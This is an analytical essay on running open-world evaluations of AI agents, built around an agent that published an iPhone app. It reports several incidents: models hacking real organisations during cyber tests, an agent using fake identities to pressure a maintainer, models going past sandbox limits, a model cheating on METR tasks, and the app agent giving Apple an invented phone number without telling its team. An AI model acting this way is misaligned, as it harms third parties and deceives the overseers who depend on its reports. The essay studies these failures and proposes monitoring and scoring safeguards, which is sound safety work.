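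The distinction between capability and alignment therefore applies to each claim separately. One run can support both the capability claim that the agent can publish an app and the alignment claim that it is honest with reviewers. A reader should discount the alignment claim if the agent knew about the test.

### When tests reached real people

An agent can bother strangers even when its task doesn't involve hacking. Kapoor and colleagues cite the hundreds of unsolicited emails that AI Village's agents tried to send as a reason to monitor agents during a run, since reading the logs afterwards is too late to stop an email.

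The incidents of summer 2026 were much more serious and happened during tests of hacking ability. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

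All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database, which held several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was available. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It notified the three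 organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing.

In its July disclosure, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. It retreated from this view after a further search turned up the January incident and closer study of the transcripts suggested that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic now also blames recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

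Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited an unnamed source who said that it had changed the other company's internal systems. The Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) then wrote to Meta questioning its containment, its ability to spot trouble during a run, and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

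In these cases the evaluators thought the agents had no internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents access on purpose, which makes its experience more relevant to open-world evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

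In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Separate runs can therefore affect each other through the internet. None of the agents tried to break out of their virtual machines, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

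These incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave while building an app. The agents had orders to hack something, and the evaluators had turned off safeguards that normally ship with the models. Most of AISI's 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count overstates the number of independent failures.

The problem extends beyond hacking. Anthropic also simulated ordinary programming jobs that agents couldn't complete without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that built the app, tried to cross those limits in 56 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. Because the jobs were impossible by design, the figures show what these models may do when they are stuck, which sometimes happens to agents on long real-world tasks.

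### Why "this is a test" is only half the message

An agent that knows it is in a test may conclude that the people it deals with are part of the test. The incidents also raise this problem, which the CRUX team's argument for disclosure doesn't cover. Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with a harmful action, the model had indicated that it thought the situation was fake in some way.

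The models were right about that, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke them, so the percentages may not apply to live settings. It is also unclear whether the belief caused the behaviour or served as an excuse for it. Anthropic replayed the real Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

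Still, clear instructions take little effort to write. Evaluators who tell an agent that it is being tested in a live setting should add that every person, company and website in it is real, and should list what the agent may and may not do. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the set-up is faulty, the claim becomes false and may lead the agent to doubt that anything around it is real, but the instruction still applies.

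### Limiting what the agent can reach

Evaluators also need controls that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Anthropic now asks outside organisations to block internet access by default when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and to check the block before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluators to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI is adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, and its evaluators will have to justify each decision to grant internet access.

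An open-world evaluation needs internet access, but rarely to every site. For the app task, evaluators could have limited the agent to Apple's sites, GitHub and technical documentation, and given it an email account that could write only to Apple and the team. These limits would prevent mass emails whatever the agent decided to do, but they might also block a site it legitimately needs. In that case, the agent can ask for access, and the evaluators can record the request as a problem with the set-up rather than count it against the agent.

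Evaluators should also confirm that the agent can complete the task by permitted means. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI and Anthropic suspect that impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden solutions, and both now call for checks that a task is solvable. Such checks would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

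### Monitoring with the power to stop a run

The daily check in the app task would have been too slow for any of these incidents. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the malicious package reached 15 systems within an hour. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but its security team didn't notice unusual data leaving a test machine until 28 July. The team ended every run within an hour of the alert, so the delay was in detecting the problem. AISI had general security monitoring, but nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

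Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that watches the first and flags anything unusual. Anthropic has since built a monitor for its own tests that can also block actions. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking matters most at night and at weekends, when people may not read a flag for hours.

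Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts of the incidents. The blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this result doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour. Other monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor should therefore compare the agent's actions with the written scope and give little weight to the agent's explanation.

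### Asking a person before anything irreversible

In the app task, the agent needed the team's approval before releasing the app to the public. But it had already submitted the app to Apple on its own, so Apple's reviewers received the false phone number. A person reading the form before it was submitted would probably have noticed that the number wasn't the team's.

Evaluators should therefore judge whether an action is irreversible from the point of view of the people it affects. Sending a message, submitting a form, publishing code, spending money and deleting someone's data all qualify. In AISI's worst case, a project maintainer who had no part in the test stopped the agent. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

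Approval steps need not spoil the measurement if the person approving only says yes or no. If they also explain what is wrong, they are helping the agent, and the team should record this help as an intervention. Approvals take staff time, but the app task would have needed only a few.

### Telling those affected, and protecting the evaluators

Before the run, evaluators can find a contact at each service the agent will use and decide who will notify them. When Anthropic published its report on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations. AISI informed GitHub before publishing, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified the users the agents had interacted with. The CRUX team had no such damage to report but still told Apple about its results before publishing.

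Outside evaluators may need protection themselves. Kapoor and colleagues want AI developers to give these evaluators access to models before release and a safe harbour, meaning protection for safety tests that would otherwise break the developer's terms of service. They cite a 2024 proposal for such protection that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to write. They argue that independent evaluators often find problems that a company's own testers miss, but may not look for them if they fear losing access or facing legal action.

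The case for this is strong, but a developer can waive only its own rules. GitHub confirmed that some of what the agents did in AISI's test violated its terms of service, which Anthropic and OpenAI had no power to waive. In a live test, evaluators also need to follow the rules of every service the agent uses or get the owner's permission first.

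## What happened when an agent built and published an iPhone app

The CRUX agent's app guides its user through breathing exercises. The agent took about 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it is now in the App Store. Model fees came to about $991, including $25 for building and submitting the app.

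Most of the steps between finished code and a public app involve no programming. The table lists them in order.

| Step | Who did it in the run | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a developer account | The team | Yes, because Apple verifies a legal identity |
| Get a certificate and provisioning profile | The agent | No |
| Build and upload the app | The agent | No |
| Write the description and make screenshots | The agent | No |
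| Publish a privacy policy | The agent | No |
| Fill in compliance forms and contact details | The agent | No, but some answers are facts only a person knows |
| Submit for review | The agent | No |
| Approve two-factor sign-ins | The team | Yes, because macOS blocks simulated clicks |
| Review the app | Apple | Apple decides |
| Release the app | The agent, once the team had approved | Yes, according to Kapoor and colleagues |

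### Opening the account

Anyone who wants to publish an app in the App Store has to join the Apple Developer Program, which costs $99 a year. According to Apple's *Program enrollment*, applicants must be legal adults and have an Apple Account with two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The store lists an individual's legal name as the seller. An organisation needs a registered business number, a working website, and an applicant with authority to sign contracts for it.

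Apple also verifies applicants' identities. Those who enrol through its developer app must photograph a passport, driving licence or similar document, and use the same device throughout. Apple's *Identity verification* rules out aliases and post office boxes.

The applicant then accepts a licence agreement, and may have to accept new ones later. *From zero to an App Store Connect app record*, a guide on a developer's blog, warns that Apple blocks the creation of new apps until the account's legal holder has signed the current agreements. Evaluators who reuse an old account should check for unsigned agreements first, or the agent may get stuck waiting for a signature that only a person can give.

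The CRUX team opened the account before the run, so the result shows what an agent can do with a verified account but not whether it could get one.

### Signing and uploading the app

Before uploading an app, a developer signs it with a distribution certificate, a digital credential that identifies the team it came from. Apple's *Certificates overview* distinguishes this from a development certificate, which belongs to one person and lets them run test versions on Apple devices. Only the account holder or an administrator can create a distribution certificate, so an agent that does this step itself needs that level of access, which also lets it do damage. For example, if the agent revokes a certificate after uploading an app but before submitting it, Apple may mark the upload as invalid.

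The developer also needs a provisioning profile, a file that links the app's registered identifier to one distribution certificate. Apple's *Create an App Store Connect provisioning profile* describes how to make one by hand. The developer chooses the type of profile, the app's identifier and the certificate, then names the profile and downloads it. The identifier must match the one inside the app. Xcode, Apple's programming tool, can also manage the profile automatically.

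Apple's *Upload builds* says developers can upload an app with Xcode, a separate app called Transporter, or a command-line tool. The command-line tool suits agents, which generally work better through text than by clicking, and software can identify itself with a signed token instead of a password. Apple then processes the upload and sends an email when it is ready. Until then, the new version doesn't appear in App Store Connect, and an agent that doesn't know this might conclude that the upload failed and try again.

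In rehearsals, the CRUX agent moved between the command line and the screen, which Kapoor and colleagues compare to how a capable human developer works.

### The listing, the privacy policy and the forms

An App Store page needs a name, a description and screenshots. Apple allows up to ten screenshots for each language, along with a subtitle and search keywords, according to *Your apps on the App Store*. The agent wrote the text and made the images itself.

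Every app also needs a working link to a privacy policy. Apple's *App Review* requires the policy to state what data the app collects, how it collects them and what it uses them for. The policy must also explain how long the developer keeps the data and how users can ask for their deletion. The agent drafted a policy and published it through GitHub Pages, which turns files in a GitHub account into a website. A breathing app presumably needs little personal data, so this policy should have been easier to write than one for a shopping or messaging app.

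Developers then answer compliance questions. They set an age rating for the app, as Apple's *App Store Connect Help* explains, and may also have to answer questions about export rules, which mainly concern encryption. An app can be held up at this point, and Apple's *Release a version update in phases* lists "Waiting for Export Compliance" as a status. An agent that wrote the app can answer many of these questions by looking at its own code, but it can't find the account holder's phone number there.

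### The invented phone number

Apple's review form includes the developer's contact details, which Apple tells developers to keep complete and up to date. In the phone number field, the agent entered a plausible number from a range reserved for fiction. It didn't ask the team for a real number, although it could message them at any time.

The team learned of this only in a later review of the logs. By then Apple had the false number, and it approved the app anyway. Its reviewers may not have called the number, or may not have considered a number that didn't work a reason to reject the app.

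Programmers routinely put fictional phone numbers into forms they are testing, and the agent may have innocently done the same. A fictional number also couldn't send Apple's calls to a stranger. But the agent submitted a real form for a real account holder. If it made up an answer about data collection or medical approval, the consequences could be much worse.

Kapoor and colleagues are more concerned about the inconsistency. The agent asked for help when it couldn't find its credentials, but made up the phone number without telling anyone. Supervisors can wait for questions if an agent always asks, and they know to check everything if it never does. When an agent asks only sometimes, they can't tell which answers need checking.

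The order of these two events is unclear. Kapoor and colleagues write that the agent asked about credentials before the phone number came up. But they also report that finding a key allowed it to resume monitoring, which began only after it had submitted the form. The order matters for any claim that the agent became more or less willing to ask for help during the run.

Whether or not the team's warning about unnecessary requests played a part, evaluators can take the simple precaution of giving the agent the account holder's real details before it starts. To test whether the agent will ask for missing information, they could leave out one harmless detail during a rehearsal.

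### Submission and the ten-day wait

Submitting an app to Apple for review takes two clicks. Apple's *Submit an app* explains that "Add for Review" only places the app in a draft and changes its status to "Ready for Review". Apple receives nothing until the developer clicks "Submit for Review". The CRUX agent completed both steps, but an agent that stopped after the first could wait indefinitely for a review that had not started.

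Its wait was still unusually long. Apple says it reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours. *How Long Does App Review Take?*, by Choicely, which sells app-building software, reports that tracked submissions in 2026 averaged roughly 6 to 15 hours in the queue and another hour or two in review. But in *App review expectations*, a post on Apple's developer site, a relatively new developer put the average for their own submissions at about five days.

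Nobody has explained why this app took ten days. Kapoor and colleagues cite reports that Apple's reviews had slowed by the spring of 2026, and Apple's *Overview of submitting for review* warns that Apple may not review submissions in the order they arrive. Apple also says that incomplete submissions may take longer, so the false phone number could have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did. Ten days is a poor estimate of how long another app would take.

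### The lost credentials

During the wait, the agent had to keep checking App Store Connect for a decision. At some point it could no longer find the login details the team had given it for the Apple developer account, so it asked for help.

A team member suggested using the same login details again and dealing with the two-factor prompt that would follow. The agent briefly searched its memory for the details but didn't try to sign in. Instead, it found an App Store Connect API key still on the machine, in the hidden folder where such keys normally go. The key lets software get information from App Store Connect without a password or two-factor prompt, and the agent used it to resume checking the app's status.

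Kapoor and colleagues count this as the agent's own failure, and the only one that required a person's help. They attribute it to memory rather than ability, because the agent could use the credentials but had lost track of where they were. That seems right, since the key had been there all along and the person didn't tell the agent where to find it. But the person's message did prompt the agent to look again, and nobody knows whether it would have done so otherwise.

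On a long task, though, forgetting can be as serious a problem as lacking skill. The agent's scaffold kept notes in daily memory files, and details can disappear from such notes whenever the agent writes a new summary. Evaluators could keep a short, fixed list of where each credential is stored (without the credentials themselves) and have the scaffold show it to the agent each time it wakes.

The agent was entitled to use the key because the team had given it the account. But a two-factor prompt that requires a person offers little protection if a key on the same machine lets an agent skip signing in. Evaluators who rely on these prompts to keep an agent out of something should first check which keys it can find.

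### What the waiting cost

The total cost was $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, which leaves $966 for the wait, a figure Kapoor and colleagues put at about $975. The agent was set to check for news every five minutes. Ten days of uninterrupted checking at that interval makes 2,880 checks, at about $0.34 each. At OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes, the agent would have made 480 checks, for about $160 at the same cost per check.

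The checking stopped for a while because of the lost credentials, and again when OpenClaw crashed and needed a manual restart. The agent therefore probably made fewer than 2,880 checks, at a little more than $0.34 each.

The average also hides that the running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour partway through the wait. Model providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and at first the agent used its entire accumulated context to check whether Apple had replied. It then began handing the checks to subagents, helpers that start with only the information they need, and keeping shorter daily memory files.

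The cost of a check fell from about $2.90 to $0.25. At 12 checks an hour, if each rate held steady and the checking never stopped, the agent spent about eight hours at the higher rate, for roughly $280, and the remaining 232 hours at the lower rate, for about $700. Because the expensive hours came first, a shorter review would not have reduced the cost in proportion. On the same assumptions, waiting one day for a decision would still have cost about $330.

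| Ten days of monitoring | Checks | Cost per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes, at the run's average cost | 2,880 | $0.34 | About $970 |
| Every 30 minutes, at the same average cost | 480 | $0.34 | About $160 |
| Every 30 minutes, at the later, lower cost | 480 | $0.25 | About $120 |
| Every hour, at the later, lower cost | 240 | $0.25 | About $60 |

Kapoor and colleagues find the change interesting because the agent made it on its own and nobody would have seen it without reading the logs. It is a real improvement, but the agent's reason for it is less certain. The agent may have been trying to save money or to avoid running out of room in its context, since shorter notes and separate helpers do both.

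An ordinary script could have saved much more money by watching the agent's Gmail inbox, because Apple emails developers when an app's status changes. The script would have run the agent only when Apple wrote, with almost no model fees. Having the agent also check once a day, in case an email went missing, would have added only ten checks.

The $1,000 for publishing an app therefore mostly reflects how often this team's agent checked for news from Apple and how long Apple took to reply. The $25 is closer to the cost of the agent's work, though neither figure includes the $99 membership or the cost of setting up the machine.

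### Releasing the app

Apple lets developers release an app automatically after it passes review, automatically but no earlier than a set date, or manually. If they choose manual release, the approved app stays out of the store, with the status "Pending Developer Release", until they release it.

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent to ask them first because, they say, Apple's policies require it. However, Apple offers automatic release as a normal option and also lets software trigger a manual release through its API. There doesn't seem to be any technical barrier to an agent releasing an app by itself. A person stayed in control here because the agent followed the instruction to ask.

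Evaluators who want the same control should check the release setting before the agent submits the app. If the agent has chosen automatic release, the app will go public as soon as Apple approves it, possibly overnight.

### How Google Play differs

On Google Play, the main store for Android apps, the wait is harder to plan for. According to Choicely, Google publishes no target for review times and says that some accounts may wait seven days or longer. Since late 2023, Google has also required people who open a new personal developer account to run a closed test before they can publish an app to everyone. The test originally required 20 testers for 14 days in a row, and Google lowered the number of testers to 12 at the end of 2024. Evaluators should check the current rule before they plan a run. An agent could set up such a test, but the evaluators would need to recruit a dozen people and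 report this as human help. The run would also take at least two weeks, however quickly the agent worked.

### The defects in the published app

The app works, but its sound switch does nothing. One of the screenshots the agent made for the store page has formatting errors.

Apple tells developers to fix faults like these two before submitting. It asks them to test thoroughly on real devices, remove all bugs, and provide screenshots that accurately show what the app does. It says that over 40 percent of unresolved issues in its reviews fall under one guideline, on app completeness, which covers crashes, placeholder content and missing information. The agent's submission passed despite a dead switch, a malformed screenshot and a false phone number. The reviewers may have missed these faults or thought them too minor to matter.

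The agent might have missed the switch because it worked through text and screenshots, which don't show whether a sound is playing. But it could have read the code it wrote for the switch. The screenshot is harder to explain, because the agent could look at images and had made this one itself.

The agent spent nearly 40 times as much on waiting for Apple as on building and submitting the app, so another hour of testing would have added little to the total cost. But its task was to get a simple app published, so it had little reason to keep improving the app once it was good enough for Apple. Evaluators who care about quality have to ask for it in the task and check it themselves.

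### What the run never tested

Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so nobody knows how the agent would have handled a rejection. Rejection was a real possibility for such a simple app, since Apple warns that it may not approve apps with little functionality. When Apple rejects an app, it lists the guidelines the app failed to meet. The developer then has to work out what is wrong, fix it and resubmit the app, and can write to the reviewers in the meantime.

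Disputing a rejection would be harder still. Developers who think Apple has misunderstood their app can appeal to its App Review Board, but only once per rejected submission, and they have to give specific reasons why the app complies. An agent would have to judge whether the reviewer was right before deciding whether to change the app or appeal. It would also have to describe the app honestly to someone who could reject it, which would be a more serious test of honesty than the phone number was.

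A more complex app would have involved paperwork that the breathing app didn't need. If an app has user accounts, the reviewers need a working login. If it asks for sensitive data, it has to explain why. Apps that work with medical hardware need proof of regulatory clearance, and gambling apps need proof of a licence. In fields such as banking and healthcare, only the company that provides the service can submit the app. An agent could fill in the forms, but many of these documents have to come from a regulator or a company.

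The run also ended before real users could test the app. Once people depend on an app, the developer has to answer their questions, fix the bugs they find and keep the app working on new versions of iOS. When a distribution certificate expires, Apple doesn't remove existing apps as long as the developer's membership is valid, but the developer needs a new certificate to upload an update. The CRUX agent lost track of its credentials within ten days, and a developer may need to manage them for years.

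## Scoring completion and human help

Publication in the App Store was a clear success criterion for the CRUX run, but it makes a poor score. The run would still have counted as a success if the team had written half the code. An agent that failed in its first minute would get the same score as one whose app Apple rejected on the last day. The false phone number doesn't affect the score either.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore also counted how often people had to intervene, and treated fewer interventions as better performance. A fuller score sheet for the app task would record the end state, milestones, interventions, cost, elapsed time and conduct (whether the agent followed the rules and told the truth).

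### Milestones for partial credit

Milestones show how far a failed run got. They are most useful when evaluators can confirm them without relying on the agent's own report, which Apple's status labels help them do.

| Milestone | How to confirm it |
|---|---|
| 1. The app runs | A person opens it |
| 2. Apple has a signed copy | Apple's email about the upload |
| 3. The privacy policy is public | The link opens on another computer |
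| 4. The listing and forms are complete | Status "Ready for Review" |
| 5. Apple is reviewing the app | Status "In Review" |
| 6. Apple has approved the app | Status "Pending Developer Release", if release is manual |
| 7. The public can download it | The store page opens on a phone outside the test |

Evaluators should check what each status label means. Apple marks an app "Accepted" when reviewers have passed it but rejected something else in the same submission, so the developer still has to fix or remove the rejected item before publishing. Reaching a milestone also shows only that the agent completed a step, which it may have done by filling in a form with false information.

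Some benchmarks break up long tasks in a similar way. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned five published papers into research problems with 39 sub-tasks in total. Converting such parts into a percentage can be misleading, because a run that reached five of the seven app milestones would score 71 percent and look nearly successful even if Apple had rejected the app.

A later CRUX evaluation shows how much can be missing after an agent completes most of the steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, produced complete papers and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in their scaffold. The reviewers rejected both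 papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Evaluators should therefore list the milestones an agent reached and those it missed, without giving a completion percentage.

### The score sheet filled in

The last column below describes an invented run, in which Apple rejects the app after two days because it does too little. The agent concludes that it can't make the app acceptable, tells the team and stops.

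| Entry | CRUX #1 | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Published | Rejected, not resubmitted |
| Milestones | All 7 | First 5; no approval or release |
| Interventions | 5, of which 1 avoidable | 2, neither avoidable: a two-factor approval and the team's phone number |
| Model fees | $25 to build and submit, about $966 to wait | $25 to build and submit, $35 to wait |
| Elapsed time | 45 minutes of work, 10 days of waiting | 45 minutes of work, 2 days of waiting |
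| Conduct | Gave Apple a false phone number and didn't tell the team | Asked for the number and reported the rejection accurately |

The invented agent was cheaper and more honest, but it published nothing. A single total would hide this. Suppose each entry is worth up to ten points. A run loses two points for each avoidable intervention and all ten conduct points for a false statement. It gets no points for cost if it spends more than $500, and none for time if it takes more than a week. The CRUX run gets full marks for its end state and milestones, eight points for interventions and nothing for the rest, which makes 28. The invented run gets nothing for its end state, seven points for its milestones and full marks for everything else, which makes 47. If the evaluators give the end state four times the weight, the CRUX run wins by 58 to 47, even though neither agent did anything differently.

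Some of these points reflect Apple's speed and the evaluators' settings rather than the agents. Low spending can be a fault. In the research evaluation, both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget for model fees unspent, although their papers hadn't met their own standard. A total score that rewards low costs would have rewarded them for giving up early. It would also let an agent offset a lie to Apple by spending less.

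Anyone who needs a short summary of the result can use a sentence instead of a number, such as "The agent published the app with one avoidable intervention, after giving Apple a false phone number."

### Who was responsible for the five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the five interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, but name only three specific causes in their paper. According to the launch essay, the agent also had to ask the team to log in to the Apple developer account, which is presumably the fourth.

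| What a person did | Why | Could a better agent have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor prompts | macOS blocks simulated clicks | No |
| Logged in to the developer account | Apple's sign-in process | Perhaps in part, because a key on the machine gave some access without signing in |
| Approved the release | The team had told the agent to ask | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | The program had crashed | It depends on whether OpenClaw is part of the agent |
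| Answered a request about lost credentials | The agent had lost track of them | Yes |

The total number of interventions depends partly on the evaluators' rules. If they had let the agent release the app itself, the total would have been four, even though the agent's ability would have been the same. The number of avoidable interventions is a better measure of the agent. The total still matters to anyone who wants to leave the agent unattended, because someone has to be available for each intervention. Evaluators should also record how many minutes each one took, since a single click and an afternoon of debugging both count as one intervention.

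The crash is the doubtful case, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that excusing it was a judgement call. They have a good argument if the question is what Claude Opus 4.6 can do, because a crash in the scaffold, the program that runs the model, is weak evidence of whether the model can handle Apple's forms. But the scaffold is part of the agent, and the team wanted to reproduce the experience of an ordinary OpenClaw user, who would also have had to restart it. If the crash counts against the agent, the result changes from one avoidable intervention to two.

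A reasonable reader could count the crash as a second avoidable intervention. The app would still be in the store, but this would double the main result in the paper's abstract, "only a single avoidable manual intervention." The simplest solution is to publish both counts and explain the difference. If the concern is spam, the crash matters little under either count, because a spammer could write a short script that restarts the program.

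Evaluators can also test whether a scaffold caused an agent's failures. In the research evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues had to fix a bug in OpenClaw that affected Anthropic's reasoning models. They later repeated one of the two experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent failed in much the same ways, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the original failures.

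If the CRUX agent had asked for the team's phone number, the team would have recorded a sixth intervention. The score sheet therefore needs a separate entry for conduct, so that an agent can't improve its result by guessing instead of asking for help.

### When help contains the answer

A restart and a hint each count as one intervention, but a person who gives a hint can be doing part of the task for the agent. The team's reply about the lost credentials didn't contain the solution, but it may have prompted the agent to look again.

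A rejection from Apple would raise the problem more sharply. Suppose Apple's reviewers write that the app is incomplete, and the agent asks the team what the reviewers mean. If someone replies that the sound switch does nothing, that person has done the diagnosis, which the evaluators wanted to test, and the agent only has to change some code. Apple's message is also a hint, but it is part of the task because every rejected developer gets one.

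Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting with the help that gives away the least. They might first send a fixed message such as "Continue with the task", then ask the agent to list what it has tried, and only then point to the problem or suggest a method. They should mark any milestone the agent reached after a hint. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, they can save a copy of the machine before giving the hint. If the step doesn't affect anyone outside the test, they can later run the copy with only the fixed message to see whether the agent finds the answer itself.

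Human help weakens a claim that an agent succeeded more than a claim that it failed. Kirgis and colleagues asked their research agents to rewrite their papers because the writing was impossible to follow. This request counted as help because reviewers would grade the writing, but the reviewers still gave the papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. If they had praised the writing, readers would have had to ask how much credit belonged to the people who requested the rewrite.

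### How a scoring rule changed METR's result

How evaluators treat rule-breaking can also decide a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

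| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. The choice also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

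Counting cheating as failure gives a model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so evaluators affect the result before they start scoring.

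Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible default for a claim about what a model can do within the rules. But evaluators should also report the figures they get by treating cheating in other ways, as METR did, because a large gap between the figures shows that the standard one depends heavily on this choice.

The choice of scoring rule matters even more when there is only one run. If a false statement to Apple breaks the rules, the CRUX run fails under METR's standard rule and succeeds under the most lenient one. If the team excludes the run, it has no result. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the app's publication and the phone number separately.

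### Setting the rules before the run

Most of these choices are defensible, so evaluators should make them, and decide which runs count, before they know which options favour their result. At $25 per submission, a company could have an agent submit 40 apps for $1,000, plus the cost of waiting, and announce only the one that Apple approved. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written research papers, which are so cheap to produce and submit that an acceptance means little if nobody knows how many papers failed.

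*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) shows how registration can work. Agents chose their own research questions, did the research on a laptop and wrote it up. After a pilot run, Fujimura registered a plan that fixed the models, settings, time limits and resources for five more runs. It also included a digital fingerprint of every file in the system, which would reveal any later change. Under the plan, every run would count once the agent received its start message, and Fujimura would not exclude or repeat a run after seeing the result.

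After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura departed from the registered plan by counting the pilot as one of the five runs and cancelling the last planned run. The paper reports this as a deviation. All five reported runs produced a finished paper, so adding the pilot didn't change the completion rate, but nobody knows how the cancelled run would have gone. Because the plan was registered, readers can compare it with the final report.

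The study also recorded permission requests, advice on the research and restart messages separately. Across the five runs, there were no permission requests and no advice from people. The agents received 14 messages telling them to resume, 12 of them after they had reached usage limits. They also received five messages that passed on a review of their draft. The resume messages had fixed wording, so nobody could use them to give hints.

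The agents did get advice from other AI models, however. A second model criticised their proposed questions, and in every run the agent changed what it compared or measured as a result. A third model reviewed the drafts and made 40 criticisms, and the agents accepted all of them at least in part. Fujimura discloses this and treats the models as parts of one system. But a reader who saw only "no human advice" might credit a single agent with the work of several, so evaluators should state which models and programs they include in "the agent".

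Elapsed time should come from a clock the agent doesn't control. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent mistook an old restart message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. No run came closer than 17 minutes to its deadline, so the error made no difference, and Fujimura took the timings from separate records.

Rules for the app task might look like this:

| Decision | Example of a rule |
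|---|---|
| Success | The store page is public within 30 days of submission |
| Stopping | The run ends after 30 days, a second rejection or $1,500 in fees, whichever comes first |
| Extensions | One at most, with the state at the original deadline also reported |
| Inclusion | Every run counts once the agent receives the task, even if the scaffold crashes |
| Scaffold failures | Restart with a fixed message; report avoidable interventions with and without them |
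| Hints | Only when the agent asks, starting with the least informative |
| False statements to outsiders | The run counts as "published with a breach" |

The rule on extensions would have helped Kirgis and colleagues. Their agents had 120 hours, and by the deadline they had submitted papers that their own reviews rated "Weak Reject". The team gave them another 24 hours to see the best they could do. It disclosed the extension, and the reviewers still rejected the papers, so the extension doesn't undermine the main finding. If the extra day had produced an acceptable paper, readers could have asked how many more days the team would have allowed.

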